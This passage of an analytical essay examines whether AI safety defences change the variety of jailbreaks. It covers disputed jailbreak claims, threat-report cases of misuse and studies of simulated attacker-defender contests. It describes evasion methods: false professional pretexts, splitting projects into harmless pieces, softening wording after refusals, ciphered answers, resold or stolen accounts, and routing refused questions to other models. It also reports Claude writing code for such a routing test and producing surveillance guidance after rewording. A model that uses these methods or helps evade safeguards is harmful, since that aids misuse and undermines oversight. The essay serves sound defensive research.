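Anthropic reports a 99% block rate for the technique in Amazon's report but gives no separate figure for variations on it. The fix also causes more false alarms during ordinary coding, which is indirect evidence that it blocks more than the exact wording. A plain request to repair code contains no persona or cipher to detect, so the classifier has to respond to the task itself. It may therefore stop many rewordings of the same request but miss other ways of presenting an attack as maintenance.

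CNAS recommends that government agencies reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, then test them on models from different companies. This would help to show whether a fix blocked a single prompt or something closer to a family of related prompts, and whether other providers needed the same fix.

### Disputed claims

Pliny's claim to have bypassed Fable 5's defences shows how hard it is to judge a jailbreak from a social media post. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that he announced the bypass shortly after Fable 5's launch. He said he had used several AI agents to help with the prompting, and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

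Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. After looking at the examples, it said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the answers and that the rest contained only general information available elsewhere. The first claim is possible, since Opus 4.8 answers many of the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block. But Anthropic was assessing an attack on its own product, and outsiders can't check either account from screenshots.

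Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Anthropic acknowledged that people can coax nearly any language model into continuing after it has refused. If the model was right to refuse, this is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, but Anthropic reserves the word for attacks that get past its main safeguards and give meaningful help with something very dangerous. Pliny may have beaten the model's training without beating the classifiers, in which case whether his attack counts as a jailbreak depends on the definition.

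In December 2026, a different researcher said that Anthropic had failed to fix a problem it had marked as resolved. The Greek news site iGuRu.gr summarises his account in *Anthropic* (2026). He had found seven jailbreaks that worked on various language models, two of them on Claude, and reported those two to the company. He says he tried one of them again shortly before Anthropic's stock market launch, and the same prompts still worked. He also says the company did not answer his messages.

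The attack is called Inception, and a jailbreak of that name had been public for more than a year and a half. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described it in April 2025 as using nested fictional scenarios and affecting a number of AI services. It is a role-play attack, the kind that providers have had the longest time to study.

This remains one researcher's claim. If it is correct, Anthropic's fix did not cover even the original prompts on the version he tested. Less alarming explanations are possible: "resolved" may have meant only that staff had closed the report, or an earlier fix may have applied to a model Anthropic has since replaced. The subject of the request also matters, because Anthropic's strongest classifiers cover only certain dangers. The same template could fail with a question about biological weapons and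 still work with one about illegal drugs.

Anthropic's draft severity scale gives such a researcher a reason to go public. A technique scores zero for discoverability while a trusted person keeps it confidential, so publishing it can raise its rating. Anthropic proposes to use these ratings to decide how to respond.

### Attacks that never become public

OpenAI's confidentiality agreements for the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 bounties cover prompts, the model's answers, findings and all communications. Secrecy has an obvious safety purpose here, since anyone who learned of a universal jailbreak for biological weapons could use it until the company blocked it. Anthropic's rules for software flaws are more open. The company supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for written confirmation first, so many of those flaws can become public after a delay, while a jailbreak under a confidentiality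 agreement may never become public.

Counts of jailbreak families can be distorted when some kinds of attack are published more often than others. Suppose people find 100 role-play attacks and 100 ciphers that work. If half of the role-play attacks become public but only a tenth of the ciphers do, the public record will contain 50 role-play attacks and 10 ciphers, and role-play will look five times as common. Real counts may be skewed in the same direction, because invited specialists probably find more of the attacks that beat the strongest filters, while amateurs are freer to post what they find.

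A family of jailbreaks may also seem to disappear when the people who use it join a private programme, which from outside would look much like a successful defence. The effect on how varied jailbreaks appear is harder to predict. The public record understates their variety if the secret attacks use new methods, but overstates it if most of those attacks rely on the same few disguises.

The providers can see much more. For Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customer data, partly so that it could study jailbreaks. With such records and its bounty reports, a company could publish the number of successful attacks in each family without releasing any prompts. After its 2025 demo, Anthropic named four groups of successful strategies but gave no counts.

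## Do people who misuse models adapt to defences or move to other models?

Fraudsters, spies and weapons developers want usable software or text, whereas people who enter bounties want to prove that a jailbreak works. They can get what they want by finding a jailbreak, making the request look innocent, or switching to another model. The best evidence of which they choose comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe misuse they have detected and stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026.

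Threat reports can't show how often misuse involves a jailbreak. Anthropic picked its cases because they were notable or new, and says they aren't typical. It gives no total for attempted misuse and doesn't count cases by method. An earlier Anthropic study, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya summarises in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), analysed 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that 67.3% had used AI for offensive tooling such as malware. But this figure doesn't show how they got the model to help, and it leaves out everyone Anthropic failed to catch.

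### Pretexts and softened wording

When Anthropic explains how people got harmful help from Claude, it often describes them hiding the purpose of the work, splitting it into parts, or rewording a request after a refusal. It seldom describes anything like the jailbreak prompts that people shared in 2023.

Some people who misused models gave a false identity. According to Anthropic, someone in China who was designing a system to intercept torpedoes posed as a manufacturer in the US defence industry. Others said nothing about their purpose. A Chinese studio advertised its more than 20 dating apps as fully human, but Claude played most of the people on them. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the charges to users. In two weeks of April 2026, these characters talked to at least 25,000 people.

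This role-play had little in common with DAN. The character didn't need to break any rules, because an honest company could have given Claude much the same instructions. A filter trained to recognise rule-breaking personas would therefore not have blocked it. Whether this counts as a jailbreak is debatable.

In other cases Claude refused some requests, and people often responded by rewording them. Claude refused to write a weekly report for a Chinese operation that monitored dissent, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. Operators of an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia negotiated milder wording after Claude identified one of their documents as political defamation. Participants in Anthropic's 2024 bounty also replaced dangerous terms with milder ones, so testers and real attackers seem to share at least this habit.

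Rewording a request didn't always get people everything they wanted. Someone running a Russian operation in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real individuals as militants, which could have led the security forces to act against them. Claude refused, and the operator settled for claims from anonymous sources.

The closest match to deliberate selection comes from companies that train their own models on Claude's answers. They especially want its step-by-step reasoning, which Anthropic tries to keep hidden. One AI lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract this reasoning. Most failed, but the lab reused the successful techniques in a larger campaign. The lab was after reasoning rather than dangerous information, but someone could search for ordinary jailbreaks in the same way.

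### Spyware and missile software in pieces

An Iranian operator used free Claude accounts in 16 single-user organisations to build tools for spying on people in Iran. When the operator asked directly for something plainly malicious, Claude refused nine times out of ten. The operator also divided the projects into web-development tasks that looked harmless individually, and Anthropic says its safeguards worked less consistently on these. The finished tools included fake login pages and a Windows program that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots. Anthropic banned the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards.

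Glukhov and colleagues had warned in 2023 of this approach, in which the user combines harmless pieces outside the model. No single exchange contained the whole project, so a provider would have to connect conversations, and in this case accounts as well, to detect it.

A group in northern Yemen used the same approach to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its members hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions. They ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

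Anthropic found the group through an internal investigation and banned the accounts. By then the group had built simulation tools that didn't depend on Claude, so the ban ended Claude's help with the weapons programme but didn't end the programme.

### Refused questions sent to another model

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system, and to do the work at a military institute. Such research can help develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic does not claim that the applicants intended harm.

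An Anthropic investigation found a platform that let dozens of life scientists use language models in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The developers knew some of these customers disliked being blocked, so they built a fallback that used a competitor's model for questions Claude would refuse.

Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised users' locations. The operator regained access within days and, a few weeks later, was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The developers also added a test before each release that failed if a question Claude normally rejects reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developers had described it as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

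This is the clearest documented case of misuse moving to another company's model. The classifier did stop Claude from answering the blocked questions. But after this change, Anthropic would have seen fewer such questions, which might have looked like a fall in demand if it checked only its own records.

People can also move to a weaker model from the same company. A researcher outside the United States spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models, so every exchange took place on Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, which have lighter safeguards. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help, and much less of an advantage than a stronger model would have. If so, the move to weaker models reduced the danger but didn't stop the research.

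### A hacking tool built on Claude

*How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes the best-known case of someone marketing a product based on jailbreaks. Researchers at the security company Cato Networks, where Maor works, followed a Russian-speaking criminal called Trim.

In a March 2026 guide on a Russian-language crime forum, Trim described six techniques for getting past Claude Opus's refusals. They included giving a false professional pretext, restricting how the model interpreted its task, and softening requests after a refusal. He said one technique worked 90% of the time. He was trying to build a reputation on the forum, so this figure deserves little weight, but another user replied in detail, confirming that the methods worked.

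In the same guide, Trim recommended several Chinese models as substitutes if Claude still refused. As a last resort, he suggested a version of the open-weight model GLM-5 with its refusals removed, on a server that cost $3 an hour to rent. He also directed readers to a reseller who sold black-market keys to Claude for $4.

In June, Trim returned with a tool that scans websites for vulnerabilities. It used a jailbroken commercial model, Claude Opus 4.8, to analyse the most serious findings and an open-weight model, GLM-5, to write reports on how to exploit them. Trim had therefore both adapted to the defences and moved to another model.

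It is less clear how much the jailbreaks added. The tool also contained 14 conventional scanning programs, which need no AI. Trim gave free access to the first 50 testers and was looking for partners to help him make money, so the product may not yet have had paying customers. Maor bases this account of the tool on Trim's forum posts and reports no attacks carried out with it.

Maor also stresses Trim's claim that he had adapted a leaked system prompt from Claude Fable 5. Maor argues that attackers can work around rules once they know the exact wording. This probably overstates the danger, because Fable 5's classifiers don't depend on its system prompt and Trim's tool used Opus 4.8.

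### Where attackers can go

The different ways of leaving a well-defended service get around different safeguards.

| Route | Model's trained refusals | Provider's filters | Account review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen or resold account on the same service | Remain | Remain | May see the wrong person |
| Weaker model from the same company | Remain | Often lighter | Remains |
| Open-weight model run privately | Remain unless someone removes them | None | None |
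| Open-weight model with refusals removed | Mostly gone | None | None |

A resold account gives the buyer a new identity but doesn't make the model more willing to answer, so the buyer may still need a jailbreak. Buying one is also risky. Anthropic found that one group selling cheap access to Claude secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details.

Someone who runs an open-weight model with its refusals removed doesn't need jailbreaks. They usually give up some ability, but for routine work the loss may now be small. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, cites an independent evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi 2.5, released about two months after Claude Opus 4.5. The evaluation found the model competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. An attacker whose work is mostly routine therefore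 has less reason to spend hours looking for a jailbreak than one who needs to find new vulnerabilities.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described AI-assisted attacks in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* in November 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in these attacks since September. The agency said the attackers were using widely available hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API lets a program send requests to a model directly.) Many of the frameworks were designed for authorised security testing, and the attackers exploited no new weaknesses.

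This is good evidence that serious attackers use open models and resold access, but weaker evidence that defences drove them there. The agency doesn't say how many used each, or whether they had tried a better-defended service first. Some may have chosen open models because they were cheap or unmonitored.

Defences can also drive away legitimate users. After a break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026, its staff wanted to use language models to help analyse a large volume of attack data. The consultancy LRQA reports that Hugging Face couldn't use public hosted models for this and turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2, which had almost no restrictions on cybersecurity work. So if people ask open models more security questions, that doesn't necessarily mean more criminals are using those models.

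Some people who meet a strong defence still try to reach a stronger model rather than settle for a weaker one. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says every attempt failed.

### Fewer jailbreaks or fewer attackers?

The number of successful jailbreaks on a service depends on how many people try as well as on how well the defence works:

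successful jailbreaks = people × attempts per person × success rate

Suppose 1,000 people each make ten jailbreak attempts on a service in a month, and 5% of the attempts succeed, giving 500 successful jailbreaks. If half of these people leave for an open model and nothing else changes, the number falls to 250, even though 5% of attempts still succeed.

The people who leave may also differ from those who stay. If the least skilled leave first, the success rate among the remaining 500 might rise to 8%, giving 400 successful jailbreaks. The defence would look better by number of jailbreaks and worse by success rate, even if it had not changed. The mix of jailbreak families would probably shift too, because beginners mostly copy well-known templates and experts can design their own attacks.

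Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Claude Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos models in the period its September report covers. Its classifiers may have prevented it, but attackers may also have had too little time with Fable 5, which was available for only three days in June and then again from July. They may also have kept using Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, the models involved in all the hacking cases Anthropic describes. Some misuse may have gone undetected.

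A provider can partly separate these explanations by running the same attacks on the old and new defences, which holds the number and skill of the attackers constant. To find out where people went, it needs information from other companies. OpenAI once told Anthropic about repeat offenders on its platform, and Anthropic used the tip to find someone who was using Claude to write fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. But the public description of the case doesn't show whether this person moved to Claude after a ban or had been using both services all along.

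### Acting on accounts instead of prompts

Unlike a classifier, which assesses a text, account review examines a person's activity over time. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, an investigation starts when automated tools, staff, outside partners or public information draw attention to an account. Investigators then examine what the user was doing, try to identify who was behind it, and ban the accounts involved. In the cases it published in March 2025, Anthropic also used tools that summarise large numbers of conversations, so investigators could see patterns without reading every message.

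Review of this kind can uncover plans that no single request reveals. One Russian procurement manager used Claude to find suppliers, write emails asking for prices, and draft tender documents, apparently to get restricted goods to Russian defence customers. Anthropic says such activity is particularly hard to detect because each request seems mundane. The requests were more revealing together, because the manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described the work as a way around European trade controls.

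Account bans hinder attackers less when their jailbreaks succeed more often. Suppose a provider bans an account after 20 suspicious attempts. An automatic rewriting method that works 1% of the time would succeed before the ban on only 18% of accounts, since 1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18. A template that works half the time would almost always succeed within the first few attempts. Bans therefore favour reliable templates, and they give attackers a reason to develop jailbreaks on a model they can run privately before using them on the commercial service.

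The strength of this effect depends on the price of a new account. In the example, the rewriting method would need five or six accounts on average. Trim's readers could buy a key for $4, so these accounts would cost about $22 in total, which would deter hardly anyone. The cost could be far higher if each account required a verified identity.

Identity checks should also make false claims of being a professional less effective. A model can't confirm that a user is a security tester or a virologist, but a provider can check their employer or institution before granting access. Anthropic argues that the most capable biology models will need such trusted-access programmes, because a classifier can't reliably tell what an expert intends to do with research that has both good and bad uses. Once real professionals can get access through these programmes, a provider can be more suspicious of anyone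 who only claims to be one in a prompt.

Split tasks are a harder problem. A provider can review sessions together to reassemble a project split across one account, but if the person used several accounts, the provider has to link them first. An operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. In a much larger campaign to copy Claude's reasoning, people affiliated with Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned these, they quickly moved their traffic to a second pool of accounts.

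Stolen accounts can defeat both kinds of check. A French-speaking hacktivist who attacked political parties and media organisations in the spring of 2026 worked for a month using only stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' own. The criminal who attacked the thirty AI companies had also tricked people into completing real identity checks for other online services, then taken over the verified sessions. A provider that trusts verified customers more than others would also trust anyone who had stolen their accounts.

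## Did defences make jailbreaks more alike or more varied?

Some attackers have responded to better defences by softening their wording, some by splitting up their projects, and others by moving to another model. Whether this has made jailbreaks more varied depends on what counts as a different jailbreak. The table groups five invented examples in four ways.

| Jailbreak | Wording | Tactic | Weakness exploited | Form of the answer |
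|---|---|---|---|---|
| A DAN prompt | Text 1 | Role-play | Competing objectives | Plain |
| A villain in a novel | Text 2 | Role-play | Competing objectives | Plain |
| A claim that developer mode is on | Text 3 | Override | Competing objectives | Plain |
| An encoded request | Text 4 | Encoding | Mismatched generalisation | Plain |
| An encoded request for an encoded answer | Text 5 | Encoding | Mismatched generalisation | Disguised |
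| Number of groups | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose an output classifier now blocks every plain answer. Attackers keep the last jailbreak and replace the other four with ones that put the answer into code words, riddles, a rare language or scattered pieces. The jailbreaks are then more varied in their tactics, with five instead of three, but more alike in the form of their answers, with one instead of two.

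Very different prompts can look alike when jailbreaks are grouped by the weakness they exploit. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, a study of 33 attacks on 20 open-weight models, concludes that attacks transfer between models because the models represent text in similar ways internally, rather than because of incidental flaws. Dozens of tactics could therefore depend on a few properties that many models share.

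### Counting families by how common they are

A simple count of families treats one that attackers hardly use the same as one they use every day. The effective number of families takes their shares into account. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the families' shares of all jailbreaks, it is

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …).

The sum in the denominator is the chance that two jailbreaks picked at random belong to the same family. Four equally common families give N = 4, but shares of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% give N = 2.4 because one family dominates.

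Suppose a provider patches the most common family. If the attackers using it spread out across the other families and the shares become 10, 30, 30 and 30%, N rises to 3.6. If nearly all of them move to the same alternative and the shares become 5, 5, 5 and 85%, N falls to 1.4. The patch worked in both cases, so we can't tell whether attacks became more varied just from knowing that a defence blocked a family.

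N also depends on whether we count attempts or successes. Niloy and Rahaman tried five kinds of prompt equally often on small open models, so N was 5 for attempts. It was about 3.0 for successes, because obfuscated and hypothetical prompts worked much more often than the others. The models' refusals made the successful attacks less varied than the attempts.

### How many tactics do people use?

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) looked for jailbreak tactics in two public collections of conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers took single-turn prompts from conversations that OpenAI's moderation service had flagged, and kept only those that a lightly safety-trained model answered harmfully. This left 16,854 prompts from people nobody had asked to attack a chatbot.

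The team read about 200 of the prompts and listed 35 tactics by hand. GPT-4 then went through all the prompts, marking the tactics it recognised and defining any that seemed new. It marked 105,438 instances, about six per prompt. Grouping definitions with similar meanings left 5,688 distinct tactics. Some were missing from earlier lists, such as opening with a content warning or using humour to disguise the harm.

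In this study, a tactic counts as new if GPT-4's description of it isn't close enough in meaning to another description, so a stricter test of similarity would have produced more tactics. The total also depends on the sample. The two collections contained 2,526 and 3,903 tactics when counted separately, only 741 more than the combined total of 5,688. They seem to have had few tactics in common, so a third collection would probably have added many more.

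Sample size also complicates comparisons with automated attacks. The researchers found 162 tactics in 400 prompts from PAIR, which is far fewer than in the real conversations but more per prompt (0.41 compared with 0.34). Neither comparison is fair, because each extra prompt adds fewer new tactics as a sample grows. Samples of equal size would allow a better comparison.

In the same study, two measures of variety gave opposite results for attacks on the small model Vicuna. Successful AutoDAN attacks were nearly identical in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.97 on a scale where 1 means identical, while successful PAIR attacks averaged 0.53. Yet the team found 36 tactics in the AutoDAN attacks and only 27 in the PAIR ones. AutoDAN starts from handwritten jailbreaks, which can each contain many tactics, so its attacks can be close copies of one another and still contain more tactics overall.

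Much of the apparent novelty in jailbreaks may come from new combinations of known tactics. There are more than 1.6 million ways to choose six tactics from the team's original list of 35. If every combination counts as a new jailbreak, attackers could keep producing new ones for a long time without inventing another tactic.

None of this shows whether defences caused the variety. *WildTeaming at Scale* counts tactics across each entire collection and doesn't compare the months before and after a defence changed.

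### What happens in simulated contests

Researchers can use a simulated contest to change the defence while keeping nearly everything else the same. One language model learns to attack while another learns to refuse. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained two open models this way and repeated the contest three times. The attacker earned a reward only when an attack succeeded. A program compared each successful attack with descriptions of seven attack families and assigned it to the closest one.

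| Family | Share of successes, first three updates | Share of successes, last three updates |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical framing | 14.4% | 63.2% |
| Format transformation (such as asking for a summary or code) | 53.2% | 15.7% |
| Instruction override | 16.8% | 7.7% |
| Harmless-looking backstory | 10.4% | 11.1% |
| Role-play | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Obfuscation | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Claims of authority | 0.7% | 0.0% |
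| Effective number of families | 2.9 | 2.3 |

Successful attacks became less varied overall, but the three contests ended very differently. At the last update, N was about 1.6 in one contest and 3.9 in another, although the two differed only in their random choices. A single contest is therefore weak evidence about which families will do best against a defence, or how many will survive.

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tested what caused the narrowing by comparing an attacker facing a defender that kept learning with one facing a defender that never changed. The main measure was spread, the average distance in meaning between attacks on the same request. After 12 updates, the attacker facing the learning defender had kept 89% of its original spread, and the one facing the fixed defender had kept 50%. After 24 updates, the figures were 55% and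 52%.

The learning defender seems to have delayed the narrowing without preventing it. Even the delay is uncertain, because Tava ran each version only once, and the two attackers already differed before the defender's first update. Each defender update was also small, so heavier training might have had a larger effect.

The narrowing more likely came from how the attacker learned. Attacks that resembled an earlier success worked 13 to 14 percentage points more often than those that resembled an earlier failure, whether or not the defender was learning. An attacker rewarded only for success will keep moving towards whatever has worked. When Tava halved the attacker's learning rate, the attacks kept 71% of their spread but succeeded less often.

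Different measures again gave different answers. By the end of the contest with a learning defender, at least 83% of the training attacks opened with the same four words. But attacks on the same request shared hardly any more three-word phrases than before, so a search for repeated phrases would have missed the change. In one of the earlier contests, the attacker used the families more evenly (N for families rose from 2.5 to 3.6) but wrote more uniform attacks within each one (the distance between them fell by more than a third).

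Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. They had a single model play both attacker and defender, and sorted its attacks using the 35 tactics from *WildTeaming at Scale*. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, but no tactic accounted for more than 30% when the defender learned as well.

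The team reports effective numbers of 1.9 and 4.6 tactics. These aren't comparable with N, since one tactic with a share of 86.3% would limit N to about 1.3. The team probably used an entropy-based formula, which gives rare tactics more weight than N does.

The learning defender may not explain the whole difference. In another version of the contest, the defender also learned but the model didn't reason privately before each move, and its attacks were the least varied of all. The attacker that faced a fixed defender also tended to drift away from the request it was supposed to rewrite and kept returning to disinformation campaigns, which explains some of the similarity among its attacks.

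*GPT-Red* (2026) reports that attacks were more diverse in a contest with several defenders at once than with a single defender. An attacker that trained alone, against defenders that didn't learn, did well mainly against those defenders. If human attackers behave similarly, differences between companies' defences may help keep jailbreaks varied, even if only a few kinds work well against each company's defence.

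An experiment's rules can also keep attacks varied. In Pahwa and colleagues' jailbreak contest, a population of four attackers used 5.4 of six tactic families on average, compared with 3.1 for a single attacker. Every attacker had started with examples from all six families, so the single attacker had abandoned about half of them. The population kept more because training regularly replaced its weakest member and rewarded attackers for differing from the others. When the team removed these rules from a parallel contest about software security, the number of tactics used fell from 5.4 to 3.2 out of six.

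Coverage also doesn't measure how often the attackers used each family. If role-play had a 90% share and the other five families had 2% each, all six would still be in use, but N would be 1.2.

In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that discards near-copies of strategies it already has, so its strategies grow more varied largely by design. The filter they trained against it caught 95.0% of unsafe prompts on average across nine tests.

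### Why people may behave differently

Simulated attackers usually optimise only for reward. People also jailbreak models for money, status or fun, and some enjoy finding a method nobody else has used. They can copy a stranger's idea, give up, or switch to another company's model. The attacker in Tava's contests could do none of these and had to fit each attack into a single message.

The judge, the program that decides whether an answer is harmful, may also influence which jailbreak families survive. It has to understand the answer, so an attack that gets the answer in a private code may earn no reward. This could help explain why obfuscation almost disappeared in Tava's contests, while people facing Anthropic's classifiers turned to it. The contests also had no output filter, so the attacker had no reason to disguise answers, and the defender was a small model that may have been bad at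 following ciphers.

The training method could make simulated attacks more uniform than human ones. It changes the attacker directly after each batch of results, while people can copy only the tactics they hear about, and news of successes spreads slowly and incompletely. A large forum or public prompt collection might reduce this difference.

### Have defences pushed attackers towards disguise?

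The best evidence that defences have narrowed the range of attacks comes from Anthropic's classifiers. The attacks that got past them mostly disguised the answer or split the request into scattered pieces. The jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues collected also suggest a narrower range, since most use ciphers and the rest use methods such as role-play, prompt injection and suffixes.

But this collection is a poor guide to how often people use each method. The team chose the jailbreaks to cover a broad range of realistic techniques, drawing on bounty reports, testers at the British and American government institutes, and academic papers. Each jailbreak appears once, however many people used it, and some combine several methods.

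The classifiers are a more convincing explanation for the ciphers than greater model capability. Newer models are better at reading and writing ciphers, which could also explain their use, but not why attackers would want the answer in one. A coded answer is harder to read and more likely to contain mistakes, so few people would ask for one unless a filter was checking the answers. Contest rules may also have contributed by attracting experts and paying them to beat these classifiers.

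Ciphers don't have the same advantage against ready-made filters. Xin and colleagues tried six attacks on GPT-4o with Llama Guard, and the fluent rewordings of PAIR and TAP went unflagged most often. If every unflagged attempt had succeeded, N across the six attacks would have fallen from 5.6 to 3.6.

This filter therefore narrowed the range of attacks that could succeed, but towards fluent rewording. Classifiers seem to let through the kinds of text they interpret poorly, which for some filters is ciphers and for others is mild language. Rewording and ciphers both hide the meaning of a request, but so do most attacks, so grouping them this way hardly helps to predict which attacks will survive the next filter.

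### Have defences multiplied the variants?

The numbered versions of DAN are the clearest example of people writing variants in response to a block. In the snapshot tests of GPT-3.5, small changes in wording also restored some of the blocked prompts' success. In both cases, attackers could change the wording and stay within the same family of jailbreak, so patching may have made jailbreaks more varied in wording but not in tactic.

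The best evidence on tactics is Liu and colleagues' contest, in which attacks were much more varied when the defender kept learning. A plausible reason is that a common tactic is a good target for training, so the attacker has to keep changing tactics. Tava's comparison is a reason for caution, because the attacker kept using hypothetical framing even as the learning defender trained on it more and more.

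The speed of defenders' updates may explain why these results differ. Attackers can keep using and improving the same tactic if a defender is slow to block it, but they don't have time to settle on one if the defender quickly blocks each tactic that works. Nobody has tested this by varying only the speed of the defender's updates.

Growth in the number of users is a strong rival explanation for the variety in public records. More people will write more versions of a prompt even if providers change nothing, and prompt-sharing websites give them a reason to post something that looks new. The thousands of tactics in *WildTeaming at Scale* fit this explanation as well as an arms race. Some of the people whose conversations the paper drew on may never have had a prompt blocked.

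### Or did more capable models change the mix?

Changes in the models explain the arrival of some jailbreak families, such as Base64 and many-example prompts, better than defences do. Defences might have made people more interested in these methods, but couldn't have made the methods work.

This explanation is much weaker for jailbreak families that stopped working. A general gain or loss of ability wouldn't explain why GPT-3.5's November 2023 snapshot became more resistant to popular templates but not to plain questions. Anthropic's tests with and without classifiers are even stronger evidence against this explanation, because both used the same model.

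More capable models may first make a family of jailbreaks possible and later help suppress it, because they also make better filters. If encoded attacks rose and then fell, we couldn't tell whether the company that built the model or the one that built the filter had changed something, unless we also knew the dates of both changes.

Researchers' changing interests could produce the same rise and fall in published attacks. Experiments that send a fixed set of attacks to two versions of a system avoid this problem, but they can't show what people would have tried next.

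### The missing measurement

To find out how a defence changes the mix of jailbreaks, researchers would need to randomly assign people to two versions of the same model that differ only in that defence, and keep a dated record of every attempt, including failures. Someone who didn't know which version each person had used would then label each attempt by jailbreak family.

Suppose N falls from 3.0 to 2.0 among people who face the defence and from 3.0 to 2.6 among those who don't. The defence would then account for 0.6 of the fall, and the other 0.4 would have happened anyway, perhaps because people copied one another. Without the comparison group, we would attribute the whole fall to the defence.

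The two groups would have to avoid sharing methods, or ideas developed in response to the defence would soon appear in both. Researchers should compare samples of equal size, so that rare families have the same chance of appearing in each. They should also repeat the calculation for wording, tactic, weakness and form of answer. A third group could face a defence that the provider updates every week, to test whether frequent changes keep attacks varied.

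No responsible company would switch off its biological weapons filter for a random half of its users, but paid testers could attack filters trained to block harmless substitute topics, such as recipes for a particular cake.

The closest existing experiment is Gandalf, a public game in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, describe a randomised version that ran from 1 October to 7 November 2024. The company behind the game, Lakera, gave each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three settings, such as a general chatbot or a tool for summarising text. Players who passed two easy levels then faced three defences in random order:

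- a check for certain words in the prompt and the reply
- a second call to a language model, which judged whether the player was attacking
- a longer and stricter set of instructions for the chatbot

The game collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players. The team labelled the prompts by attack category, and players proved that an attack had worked by entering the password. Players met these defences in random order, so grouping players by the first one they met allows a fair comparison of how people respond to each. The team has published the data, so other researchers could calculate N for each defence.

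Pfister and colleagues mainly studied how well the defences worked and how much they inconvenienced ordinary users, but they also sent the last prompt from each session to all three defences. Only 14.5% of these attacks failed against all three. Each defence let through attacks that another would have blocked, so players had a reason to use different methods against different defences.

The experiment had no group that kept playing without any of the three defences. The easy levels always came first, so any change in the later levels could be due to practice. A password is much easier to disguise than a long set of instructions, which probably makes encodings more attractive in the game than in real misuse. Five weeks may also be too short for a successful trick to spread widely. But the ordinary version of Gandalf has been online since May 2023, and players have submitted over 40 million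 prompts and guesses, so Lakera may already have a long enough record to show how attacks changed over time.
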